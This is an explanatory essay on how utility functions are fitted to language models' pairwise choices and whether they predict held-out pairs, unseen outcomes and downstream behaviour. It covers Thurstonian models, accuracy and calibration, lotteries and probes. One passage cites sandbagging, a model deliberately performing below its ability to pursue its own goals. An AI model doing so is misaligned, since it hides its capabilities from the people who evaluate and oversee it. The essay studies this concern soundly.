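# Whether utility functions fitted to language model choices predict novel choices

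## What is being predicted, and why prediction is the test

Researchers measure the preferences of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking them to choose between short descriptions of possible states of the world, or outcomes. From the answers they calculate a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the preferred one of any two has the higher number. Economists have long used utility functions to summarise people's choices. With language models, the numbers often fit the answers closely. Some researchers take this as evidence that values have emerged in the models, while others think the numbers only summarise survey answers and may have no bearing on anything else a model does. Which view is right depends largely on how well a utility function predicts choices that were not used to calculate it.

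In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. Examples include "You receive a kayak", "You receive a horse", "You receive $10" and an hour spent writing an essay on Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. For each pair, the researchers labelled the outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the letter as an answer.

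Suppose a model picks the essay over the horse, the horse over the kayak, and the kayak over the $10. A researcher gives the essay, horse, kayak and $10 utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which fit all three choices. Four outcomes make six pairs, so there are three pairs the model hasn't seen. One is the essay against the kayak. The utility function predicts that the model will pick the essay, because 4 is greater than 2. The model could pick the kayak instead, so offering it this pair tests the utility function.

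### Preference, utility and choice

A preference is between two outcomes. In practice, a model prefers a horse to a kayak if it usually picks the horse when a researcher offers both. Its answers vary when the researcher repeats the question or swaps the order of the options. A model that picks the horse 17 times out of 20 therefore prefers the horse, and one that splits its answers evenly counts as indifferent.

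Preferences are complete when, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is different from having no view. Someone indifferent between a career in law and a career in music would choose law if the firm added $100 to the salary, but someone with no view on which is better might still be torn. Mazeika and colleagues allow for incomplete preferences in theory, but a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" can hardly reveal them, because indifference and having no view may both produce an even split between the two answers.

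A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If the imagined model picked the essay over the horse, the horse over the kayak and the kayak over the essay, its preferences would form a cycle. No numbers could fit these preferences, because the essay's number would have to be higher than itself.

Complete and transitive preferences over a list of outcomes guarantee a utility function U, with U(x) greater than U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters here. Utilities of 100, 7, 2 and 0 would make the same predictions as 4, 3, 2 and 1. (Many of the studies use a probabilistic version, the Thurstonian model, in which the distances between the numbers matter too.)

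Such a function rules out many possible sets of answers if the list of outcomes stays fixed. Leaving ties aside, a model can answer the six questions about four outcomes in 64 ways, and only 24 of those fit some ranking. After the three answers above, the remaining three questions allow eight combinations, and only one fits. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and fewer than one in nine million possible sets of answers fits any ranking, so a model that answered at random would almost certainly fail.

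These definitions don't specify whether the choice has consequences for the chooser. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, which a model reports without facing any consequences. Researchers infer revealed preferences from choices whose consequences the chooser then faces. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had models choose between two tasks and then perform the one they had picked. *Social Priors* (2026) uses their design, with the model naming its choice on the first line of its reply and doing the work below it. The only consequence is having to do the chosen task, but economic experiments that pay people according to their choices follow the same logic.

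*Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses "revealed" more loosely, for decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios, as opposed to the principles a model endorses in general terms. For example, a model might answer whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and then, in another prompt, decide what to do when it controls a trolley heading for five people. Wang and colleagues object that the second prompt is still hypothetical, because the model has no good reason to think it faces a real trolley. They seem right. A vivid scenario adds detail without giving the answer any consequences, and a model could choose very differently when its answer does have consequences.

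### Why fitting past behaviour is not enough

Suppose the imagined model does pick the kayak over the essay, completing the cycle. No utility function over the four outcomes then fits its choices, but one can still be found by redescribing the options. If a kayak offered against an essay counts as a different outcome from a kayak offered against $10, the model never contradicted itself. Redescription always succeeds if each outcome is a complete history of everything the model observed and did, because a function can assign a utility of 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other history. Any behaviour, whether a robot's random twitching or a careful planner's choices, is therefore consistent with some utility function that ranks it highest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2018, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior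 of advanced AI?* restates it.

Such a function cannot predict the model's next answer. Whether the model chooses A or B, the defender can assign a 1 to the resulting history afterward. Attributing preferences to a model is informative only if it rules out some possible choices in advance.

Shah's critics mostly contest what follows from this. The post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* grants that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important link between consistent choice and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against him. The most useful reply here is *a simple toy coherence theorem*, in which utility may depend only on the final state of the world, not on the steps towards it. Under that restriction some behaviour fits no utility function, so a successful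 fit is informative. Without it, some utility function fits any behaviour, because it can reward each step heavily enough to make that step optimal. A researcher who fixes the list of outcomes before asking any questions imposes a similar restriction, and can use pairs left out of the fitting to test whether the model's choices respect it.

Choices made under uncertainty are harder to interpret because they depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make medical diagnoses from incomplete evidence. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, m the cost of missing an illness and f the cost of a false alarm. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of (1 − p) × f, and diagnosing health an expected cost of p × m. Leaving aside the option to defer, a model that minimises expected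 cost diagnoses illness when m/f exceeds (1 − p)/p. We therefore can't tell how such a model weighs the two errors from its diagnosis alone, without knowing what probability it gives to illness. If it puts p at 0.2, a diagnosis of illness implies that it gives a missed illness more than four times the weight of a false alarm. If it puts p at 0.5, the same diagnosis implies only that it gives a missed illness more weight than a false alarm.

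Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability separately and estimated the costs from the probability and the diagnosis together. They used these estimates to predict how much the models' decisions would improve after a change in the prompt, such as an instruction to apply different costs, and compared the predictions with what happened. There would be no particular reason to expect accurate predictions from an estimate that only redescribed the original diagnoses.

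Some choices, though, are easy to predict without fitting a utility function. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a later experiment, reports that the models' rankings were mostly similar and intuitively sensible, with more lives saved ranked above fewer and elephants above cockroaches. A utility function should therefore be judged on the pairs where a sensible guess would be wrong.

### Five degrees of novelty

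How much we learn from a correct prediction also depends on how different the new case is from the questions used to fit the utility function. The table lists five degrees of novelty, using the earlier example of the model that ranks the essay above the horse, the kayak and the $10.

| Degree | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pair | The essay or the kayak? The model has compared each with the horse but never with the other. |
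| 2 | An outcome | The essay or a pet parrot? No earlier question mentioned a parrot. |
| 3 | The wording or surroundings | The essay or the kayak, in French, or after many pages of computer code? |
| 4 | The kind of response | "What would you like to do or have this afternoon?", with no options listed. Or: write the essay or edit a chapter of a novel, then do the chosen task. |
| 5 | The outcome's role | The model translates a text for a competition. The prize is time to write the essay in one prompt and $10 in another. Which translation is better? |

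Predicting a new pair requires only that the model answer one survey consistently. Such consistency is a real achievement, as the counting above shows, but it could have many causes. A model that always picked the option with more letters would have perfectly transitive preferences, and a utility function would predict its answers without error. Those predictions would not show that the model valued length outside the survey.

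Choices involving an unseen outcome are harder to predict because a list of fitted numbers contains no entry for the parrot. The researcher needs a rule that turns descriptions into utilities. For quantities of a single good, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of a quantity N often fits very well to a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where a and b are constants. If money followed such a curve, the utilities of $10 and $500,000 would place $5,000 a little over halfway between them, and the researcher could test that prediction even if no earlier question had involved $5,000. Outcomes like the parrot require a more general rule, such as a probe, which is a simple statistical model that estimates an outcome's utility from the language model's internal activity while it processes the description. A rule that works on new outcomes suggests that the ranking follows some general feature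 of them, though that feature might be as superficial as the length of the description.

Rewording a question tests whether the fitted utilities depend on the outcomes or on how the question is asked. Translating or relabelling the options should not change a model's preferences, but other changes might. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many models consistently answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in detailed scenarios when allowed to, which leaves few preferences to compare. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve system, found that hiding the social context of a game about dividing money shifted the models' choices. This makes it harder to use one utility function for all settings, but the models need not be inconsistent, since sharing with a person and splitting an abstract sum may be different outcomes. The character a model plays is also part of the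 context. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes an evil persona whose preferences run against those of the model's usual assistant. Utilities fitted to the assistant would tend to predict the opposite of what that persona chooses.

Researchers can also replace the choice between two lettered options with an open-ended question. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, asked a model which painting it would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The model must think of an option before it can choose it, so a wrong prediction may mean only that the top-ranked painting never came to mind. Making the model carry out its choice has a different limitation. Researchers have to use options that can actually happen to a language model, which in practice means tasks. Testing predictions about tasks therefore provides little evidence about choices among the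 kayaks, horses and national governments that fill much of the original surveys.

At the far end, the model gives advice, writes a report or keeps trying to complete a job, and the outcome is a consequence of its work rather than an option it chooses. Worries about misaligned AI mostly concern behaviour of this kind. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can sandbag in pursuit of its own goals only if its preferences influence its behaviour, and the paper notes that this influence is often assumed but had not been rigorously tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence for it, reporting that how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

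Utilities that predict choices well at one degree can fail at the next. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted the choice in about 94 percent of held-out pairs. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. The models did not write reliably better for outcomes they ranked highly than for outcomes they ranked low.

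Failure to predict hypothetical choices doesn't necessarily mean failure to predict real ones either. If a model picks whichever option is labeled A when two outcomes seem equally good, its choices may look erratic when the options are swapped. The same model may still pick the same task every time when it has to do the work.

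## How utilities are fitted and scored

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a useful utility function has to predict how often a model will pick each option. Mazeika and colleagues described a procedure for fitting such functions, and several later studies have adopted it with small changes.

### From answers to frequencies

The prompt presents the two outcomes as observations about the world and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model therefore compares the worlds that the two observations suggest, and its utilities depend on how it fills in the rest of each world. For example, Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a fairly low utility to the news that cancer has been cured.

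They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1.0, the usual default. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model picks the essay over the horse in 16 of the 20 answers, the observed frequency is 0.8.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's probability of picking the essay. If the true probability is 0.5 and the answers are independent, the frequency has a standard error of 0.11. Mazeika and colleagues concede that the resolution is limited, but say that asking more times changed the utilities very little. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. GPT-4o's utilities were somewhat more sensitive to the number of answers.

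Because the two orders are combined, the utilities also predict a model's average choice over both orders, while a single answer may depend on the order too. A model that answers "A" whichever outcome comes first will pick each outcome ten times in 20 answers, and the fitting treats it as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is indifferent, but this is disputed. The utility function gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, although anyone who knew the model's habit could predict all 20 answers.

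### The Thurstonian model

An ordinary utility function predicts that a language model will always pick the essay over the horse, which is wrong for one that picks the essay 16 times out of 20. The Thurstonian model allows for this variation by drawing a new value for each outcome x every time the language model answers, from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model then picks the option with the higher value.

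If the values of x and y vary independently, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The model picks x when this difference is positive, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. It equals 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.84 when z is 1 and about 0.98 when z is 2.

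Suppose the essay, the horse and the kayak have means of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and every variance is 0.5. The square root is then 1 for every pair, so only the differences between the means matter:

| Pair | Difference in means | Predicted probability | Used in the fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay over horse | 0.8 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Horse over kayak | 0.7 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Essay over kayak | 1.5 | 0.93 | No |

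The researcher starts from the observed choice frequencies and estimates the means. A computer program begins with arbitrary means, calculates the choice probabilities they imply, and adjusts the means until those probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as possible. If the variances are fixed at 0.5, frequencies of 0.79 and 0.76 imply differences between means of about 0.8 and 0.7. The essay's mean is then about 1.5 above the kayak's, so the model should pick the essay about 93% of the time.

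The prediction is less precise if the variances can differ, as they can in the full model. If the horse's value varies a lot, its mean must be far below the essay's and far above the kayak's to produce the same two frequencies, so the essay should beat the kayak almost every time. Other variances lower the prediction to about 0.76. The essay is more likely to win in every case, but we need more comparisons to say how much more likely.

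Adding the same constant to every mean doesn't change the predictions, nor does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning. Zhou and Ackerman shift their fitted utilities to average zero, but this is only a convention.

Some researchers use the simpler Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single strength λ and no variance. The probability of picking x over y is 1 / (1 + e^(λ(y) − λ(x))). *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this model to choices between films. The model's predictions closely resemble those of a Thurstonian model with equal variances.

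### Which pairs to ask about

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and asking about each one 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about a small share of the pairs, and let the fitted utilities guide which ones:

1. Choose random pairs so that each outcome appears in exactly two. Ask about them and fit the Thurstonian model.
2. Among the remaining pairs, find those in the lowest 10 percent by difference in means and also in the lowest 20 percent by how many comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.
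3. Ask about up to 500 of these, picked at random. If too few qualify, relax the two limits, and fill any places still left with random pairs.
4. Refit the model to all the answers so far, and go back to step 2.

With 500 outcomes, the default settings give 17 rounds after the first. The paper reports a total of 8,965 pairs, or about 7 percent of all possible pairs. On average, each outcome appears in about 36 of the 8,965 pairs.

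The algorithm favours close pairs because their answers are the hardest to guess. Once a model has clearly ranked a kayak above an asteroid that devastates the Earth, asking about the two again would add little information. Sorting any list likewise takes the fewest questions when each answer is hard to guess. There are 500! ways to rank 500 outcomes without ties, and a single answer can at best rule out half of those remaining, so even a perfectly consistent model would have to answer about 3,770 questions to reveal its ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report that their algorithm is more accurate than random sampling with the same number of questions.

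They also describe an optional last step, in which the researcher adds the fitted model's most confident predictions to the data as if they were answers, then refits that model. These added predictions contain no new information about the language model.

### What would refute the model

In the Thurstonian model, the probability of picking x over y exceeds 0.5 exactly when x has the higher mean utility, whatever the variances. The model's predicted favourites therefore always follow a ranking. If a language model's choices among the essay, the horse and the kayak form a cycle, the Thurstonian model can predict at most two of the three favourites correctly. If the three preferences are equally strong and the variances are equal, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same mean and predicts an even split for every pair.

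Some random utility models can produce such a cycle. Suppose a language model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random: essay, horse, kayak; horse, kayak, essay; or kayak, essay, horse. It will pick the essay over the horse, the horse over the kayak, and the kayak over the essay, each two-thirds of the time. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, but the values of the outcomes vary together, whereas the Thurstonian model assumes that they vary independently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for using several rankings.

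A few cycles may also be due to chance, since a model that is nearly indifferent between three outcomes could easily produce one. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* compares the share of cycles in a model's choices with the share in two simulations that use the same pairs and the same number of questions. In the first, every choice is random, so if each pair is asked once, a quarter of all triples will form cycles on average. The second draws its choices from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, so all its cycles come from noise around a real ranking. If a language model produces many more cycles than the second simulation, one ranking can't capture its preferences. Statisticians are also working on formal tests for the family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, as in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025).

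Even with 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, a model can't fit most sets of answers. Only about 2^3,767 of the 2^124,750 possible sets of favourites fit a ranking, an even smaller share than with ten outcomes. The fitting can still pick up some noise, because there are only about nine observed pairs per parameter. If the answers came from coin tosses, the best-fitting utilities would match somewhat more than half of the pairs used to find them, but only about half of new pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested a simulated random chooser, and the fitted utilities scored 50.3 percent, about what we'd expect on pairs left out of the fitting.

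### Why an unseen outcome needs an extra rule

In the example above, the essay and the kayak are a held-out pair. The formula can predict the choice between them because each has been compared with the horse, and those comparisons determine both means. The model can rank two outcomes only if a chain of comparisons connects them.

If a pet parrot appeared in none of the questions, no chain of comparisons connects it to the other options. The predicted probability of choosing the essay over the parrot depends on μ(parrot) and σ²(parrot), and the data don't constrain either. A mean of −5 and a mean of 5 fit the observed answers equally well, so the predicted probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1. More questions about kayaks and horses wouldn't help. A high score on held-out pairs is therefore no evidence that the same fitted utilities can predict choices involving the parrot.

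The extra rule can calculate the mean and variance from features of the outcome. In a linear probe, these features are the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on that make up the language model's internal activity, and the mean is

μ(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b,

with the same weights for every outcome. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes of this kind and found that, in larger models, they predicted choices almost as well as separately fitted utilities. Their description doesn't say that they left whole outcomes out of the training, though, and the difference matters. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they probed, has 4,096 such numbers at each layer. A probe with 4,096 weights can reproduce almost any 500 utilities, including random ones, so it could do well on new pairs of familiar outcomes without having learned anything that applies to parrots. To test the rule, a researcher would have to set some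 outcomes aside, train the probe on comparisons among the others and then ask about the ones set aside.

The utility of N units of a good can be modeled as a logarithmic curve, a ln N + b, which covers any number of quantities with two parameters. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these curves after estimating a separate utility for each quantity. They dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, so the close fits among the remaining goods are partly a result of selection.

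Without a curve, the Thurstonian model fits separate means for $600,000 and $800,000 and doesn't use the fact that one amount is larger, so a few noisy comparisons could put them in the wrong order. Zhou and Ackerman check for such errors by testing whether their fitted utilities rise with the number of people or animals saved.

Under the standard rule, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, an even chance of the essay or the kayak has a utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.45. That is slightly more than the horse's 0.4, so the model should be close to indifferent between the lottery and the horse. If the horse's mean were 0.6, the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same, but the model should prefer the horse to the lottery. Predictions about lotteries therefore depend on the distances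 between utilities as well as their order.

### How accuracy depends on the pairs

To calculate held-out accuracy, the researcher checks whether the outcome with the higher mean is also the one the model picked more often. The result depends on how the test pairs were chosen. The first version of *Utility Engineering*, from February 2025, reports test accuracy, but its description of the fitting doesn't explain how the test pairs were chosen. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year states that they were always a random sample of pairs held out from the fitting.

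Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5 percent of all pairs as a fixed test set and run the algorithm on the other 95 percent. The algorithm mostly selects close pairs, so a test set made of the pairs left at the end would contain too few close ones and be too easy. The fixed test set had between 459 and 701 pairs for each group of outcomes. With 459 pairs, an accuracy of 94 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point.

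*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* uses five-fold cross-validation instead. The researcher divides the pairs into five parts, fits the model to four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted.

Other scores measure fit rather than prediction. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) collected preferences on all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios and measured coherence by how accurately a Thurstonian model matched them. The model has about 36 pairs for each parameter, so fitting noise probably inflates the score only a little. Still, a held-out score is better evidence that the fitted ranking predicts new answers.

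Even a proper random sample contains many easy pairs if the list of outcomes is varied enough. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes an asteroid that devastates the Earth and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, and anyone can guess which of these a chatbot will prefer without using a utility function. Its choice between ten terabytes of cloud storage and a popular domain name is much harder to guess.

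Suppose that in 80 percent of the test pairs the two outcomes are far apart in utility, and the fitted model predicts 99 percent of these choices correctly. In the other 20 percent the outcomes are close, and it predicts 60 percent correctly. Its total accuracy is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 60, or about 91 percent. With the same accuracy on each kind of pair, the total would be about 97 percent if only 5 percent of the pairs were close, and about 80 percent if half of them were. A difference in accuracy between two studies may therefore come entirely from their lists of outcomes.

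The 91 percent is also only two percentage points higher than a simple alternative would score. Someone who used common sense to get 99 percent of the distant pairs right, the same as the fitted utilities, and guessed at random on the close ones would score 89 percent. Researchers could make the contribution of the utilities clearer by reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs, or by comparing it with the accuracy of such guesses.

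Accuracy on close pairs is limited because the observed favourite is uncertain. If a model's true probability of picking the kayak over the horse is 0.55, then in 20 independent answers the kayak wins a majority only 59 percent of the time. It ties 16 percent of the time and loses the other 25 percent. Even a researcher who knew the true probability would often fail to predict the observed favourite. Some of the errors on close pairs therefore come from sampling noise rather than the utility function, and asking about each test pair more times would reduce them.

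### Calibration and log loss

Predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same towards accuracy because both favour the same option, so accuracy ignores much of what the Thurstonian model predicts. Means of 100, 7 and 2 for the essay, the horse and the kayak would give the same accuracy as 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, even though, with the same variances, the larger means imply that the language model would practically never pick the horse over the essay. The variances affect accuracy only by influencing the fitted means.

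A fitted model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the language model picks each option. Across the held-out pairs where the fitted model gives its favourite a probability of about 0.8, the language model should pick that favourite in about 80 percent of its answers. If it picks the favourite in 95 percent, the fitted utilities are too close together or the variances too large, even if the favourite is the option the language model picks more often in every pair.

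Log loss combines calibration and the ability to tell pairs apart in one number. If the language model picks x with frequency q and the fitted model gives x probability p, the loss for that pair is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Lower is better, and the loss is lowest when p equals q. Suppose a language model picks the kayak over the horse in 12 of 20 answers. A prediction of 0.55 has a loss of 0.68, close to the minimum of 0.67. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85, far worse than the 0.69 for predicting an even split. Both predictions count as correct when we measure accuracy.

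A researcher who only wants to know which of two outcomes a model prefers doesn't need these measures. But predicting choices between lotteries, or working out how many kayaks are worth one horse, relies on the distances between utilities and so requires evidence that those distances are right. Mazeika and colleagues draw conclusions from both the ranking and the distances, but when they score the held-out pairs, they reduce each set of 20 answers to the outcome the model chose more often. Their accuracy figures therefore support the ranking much more directly than the distances.

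## Results on held-out pairs from the same survey

### The first results

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of 18 open and 5 proprietary models, using the same 500 outcomes for each model. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers compared the models' capabilities using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

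The fitted utilities predicted choices on the test pairs more accurately for more capable models. These models also had clearer preferences and fewer cycles. In randomly drawn sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for choices made by coin toss. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

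At least part of the trend arises simply because small models are worse at following questions. If a model answers "A" to nearly everything, it will seem indifferent between most outcomes, and chance will often decide which one counts as its favourite, so no utility function could predict those favourites. A larger model that takes in both options would give more predictable answers and form fewer cycles, whether or not it had any values that the small one lacked. Still, the largest models answered a long and varied survey consistently enough for one ranking to predict new pairs.

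### Replication on newer models

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure in 2026 on four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes each, as a check before their writing experiment. Three lists describe lives saved, such as 1,000 Buddhists, 60 giant pandas or 60 people from Kenya, and the fourth contains US policy proposals. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that the fitted utilities predicted correctly.

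| Model | Religions | Animals | Countries | Policies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.6 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.7 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.3 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 95.6 |
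| Mean | 98.6 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 94.4 |

Policies are the hardest list to predict on average, but the hardest for only three of the seven models. Religions are the easiest for all seven. For MiMo V2.5 Pro, the utilities predicted all of the roughly 700 held-out pairs about religions.

The religion list is probably so easy to predict because the number of people saved ranges from 1 to 1,000. Every model's three highest-ranked outcomes on this list involve 1,000 people, and its three lowest involve one person. Someone who always guessed the larger number would get many of these pairs right without fitting a utility function. The number matters less for animals. Qwen3.6 Plus ranks one cockroach, two cockroaches and 60 cockroaches below everything else on the list, so guessing well would also require considering the species.

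Policies come without numbers, but someone who expected left-leaning answers would probably still predict the choices well. The same three proposals rank lowest for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1: a nationwide abortion ban, wider use of the death penalty, and a border wall with mass deportations. Without scores for simple guesses like these, it's hard to say how much the fitted utilities improve prediction.

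An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues provides a very rough baseline. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate panels of six American citizens, who voted on pairs drawn from 373 outcomes. Before any training on these votes, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority on 73.2 percent of the test pairs. If one chooser's preferences typically predict another's about 73 percent of the time, then 94 percent is a considerable improvement. But the two figures come from different lists of outcomes and different models, and a stronger model might have agreed with the panels more often.

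The newer results also show a weaker link between accuracy and model size. Fitted utilities predict the choices of Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, about as well as those of the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of the cost, but their table gives no reason to expect that those would be harder to predict.

Only the pairs were new in this test, since each outcome had already appeared, on average, in more than 20 of the pairs used for fitting. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic, so random variation should explain few of the errors. The rest therefore come mostly from imprecise utilities, the order of the options, or choices that don't follow a single ranking.

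### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* examines the last of these possibilities in seven open models. It uses four lists of 50 items, each with its own question: which joke is funnier, which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The paper compares a single Bradley–Terry ranking with a random mixture of up to five rankings.

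The mixture predicted the frequencies in held-out pairs at least as well in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the car accident, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. The number of rankings needed varied by model. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every list except jokes, where it needed about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the car accident.

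The paper also tests whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. Suppose a language model picks the essay over the horse 79 percent of the time, and the horse over the kayak 76 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it must then pick the essay over the kayak at least 79 percent of the time. The language models broke this rule by more than chance would explain on nearly every list.

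The paper treats the rule as a property of all random utility models, but it holds only if every outcome's value is equally noisy. As we saw, under the full Thurstonian model, the essay can beat the kayak only 76 percent of the time. Many of the violations could therefore be consistent with the model Mazeika and colleagues used. Cycles are inconsistent with that model, and the paper reports one from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A fair test of the mixture would compare its predictions with those of the full Thurstonian model, not just with those of Bradley–Terry models.

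### Lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of $0, to test the distances between utilities.

Each model compared a lottery between two prizes with other outcomes, and its answers were used to fit a utility for the lottery. The error is the difference between this utility and the average utility of the two prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 and $0 are equally likely and have utilities of 1 and −1, the average is 0, so a fitted utility of 0.3 would be an error of 0.3. The mean error was smaller for more capable models.

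Some of this closeness is expected, because any sensible chooser would rank the lottery between its two prizes. In the example, a lottery utility picked at random between −1 and 1 would differ from the average by a mean of only 0.5. The errors are therefore informative only relative to the gap between the prizes' utilities.

The researchers found the same trend for implicit lotteries, whose probabilities the model has to infer. For example, they compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. The correlation between the size of the error and the MMLU score was −0.68. They argue that the models must be combining their preferences with knowledge of the world, since the prompt contains no probabilities to plug into a formula.

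A model could pass this test without being able to predict who is likely to win if its utilities for the candidates are close together. For example, if three possible Democratic winners have utilities of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, every possible weighting gives an average between 1.0 and 1.2. Candidates with very different utilities would make a better test.

Neither kind of lottery was an unseen outcome, because each lottery's utility was fitted to the models' answers to questions about it. But averaging requires no further fitting, so a researcher could use it to predict choices about a lottery that appeared in no earlier question. Mazeika and colleagues measured how close the average was to the fitted utility, but not how many such choices it would predict.

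### Means and ends

A model might also value an outcome because of what it leads to. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, known as Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose that working hard gives someone a 70 percent chance of promotion, and coasting gives a 20 percent chance. If a model cares only about the result, and promotion is worth 2 and no promotion −1, then working hard should be worth

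0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1,

and coasting should be worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4.

The researchers used the model's choices to fit utilities for all four states. They then searched for the values of the two final states that best reproduced the four utilities through these equations, and measured the remaining mismatch. This mismatch was much smaller for more capable models.

Two adjustable values might fit four utilities fairly well by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The mismatch was much larger, which they take as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

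However, a model that prefers whatever sounds good could produce the same pattern. Suppose it assigns utilities of 0.5 to working hard, −0.5 to coasting, 1 to promotion and −1 to no promotion, without considering whether working hard leads to promotion. The realistic probabilities imply utilities of 0.4 for working hard and −0.6 for coasting, which are close to the assigned ones. Swapping the probabilities gives −0.6 and 0.4, which are far from them. The control would therefore give the result Mazeika and colleagues found, even though the model valued nothing as a means. Scenarios in which an unpleasant step leads to a good result, such as painful surgery that cures a disease, would distinguish the two explanations.

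As with the lotteries, every outcome in the held-out pairs also appeared in the data used for fitting. The test checks whether the fitted utilities of these outcomes are correct relative to one another.

### Reading utilities from internal activity

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes that predicted choices in larger models almost as well as separately fitted utilities did, but they don't report keeping any outcomes out of the training. The result is therefore evidence about new pairs of familiar outcomes, whose utilities a probe could have memorised. Probes on later layers did better, but this doesn't rule out memorisation. Early layers have combined less of each outcome's description, so they would also give a memorising probe less information for telling outcomes apart.

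*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have something like good and bad feelings, describes a similar comparison by Ren and colleagues. Utilities fitted to models' preferences between experiences matched those preferences with 84.6 percent accuracy, and probes of the models' internal activity reached 82.9 percent. The small gap suggests that this activity contains most of the information in the utilities, but it doesn't by itself show that a probe would work for a new experience.

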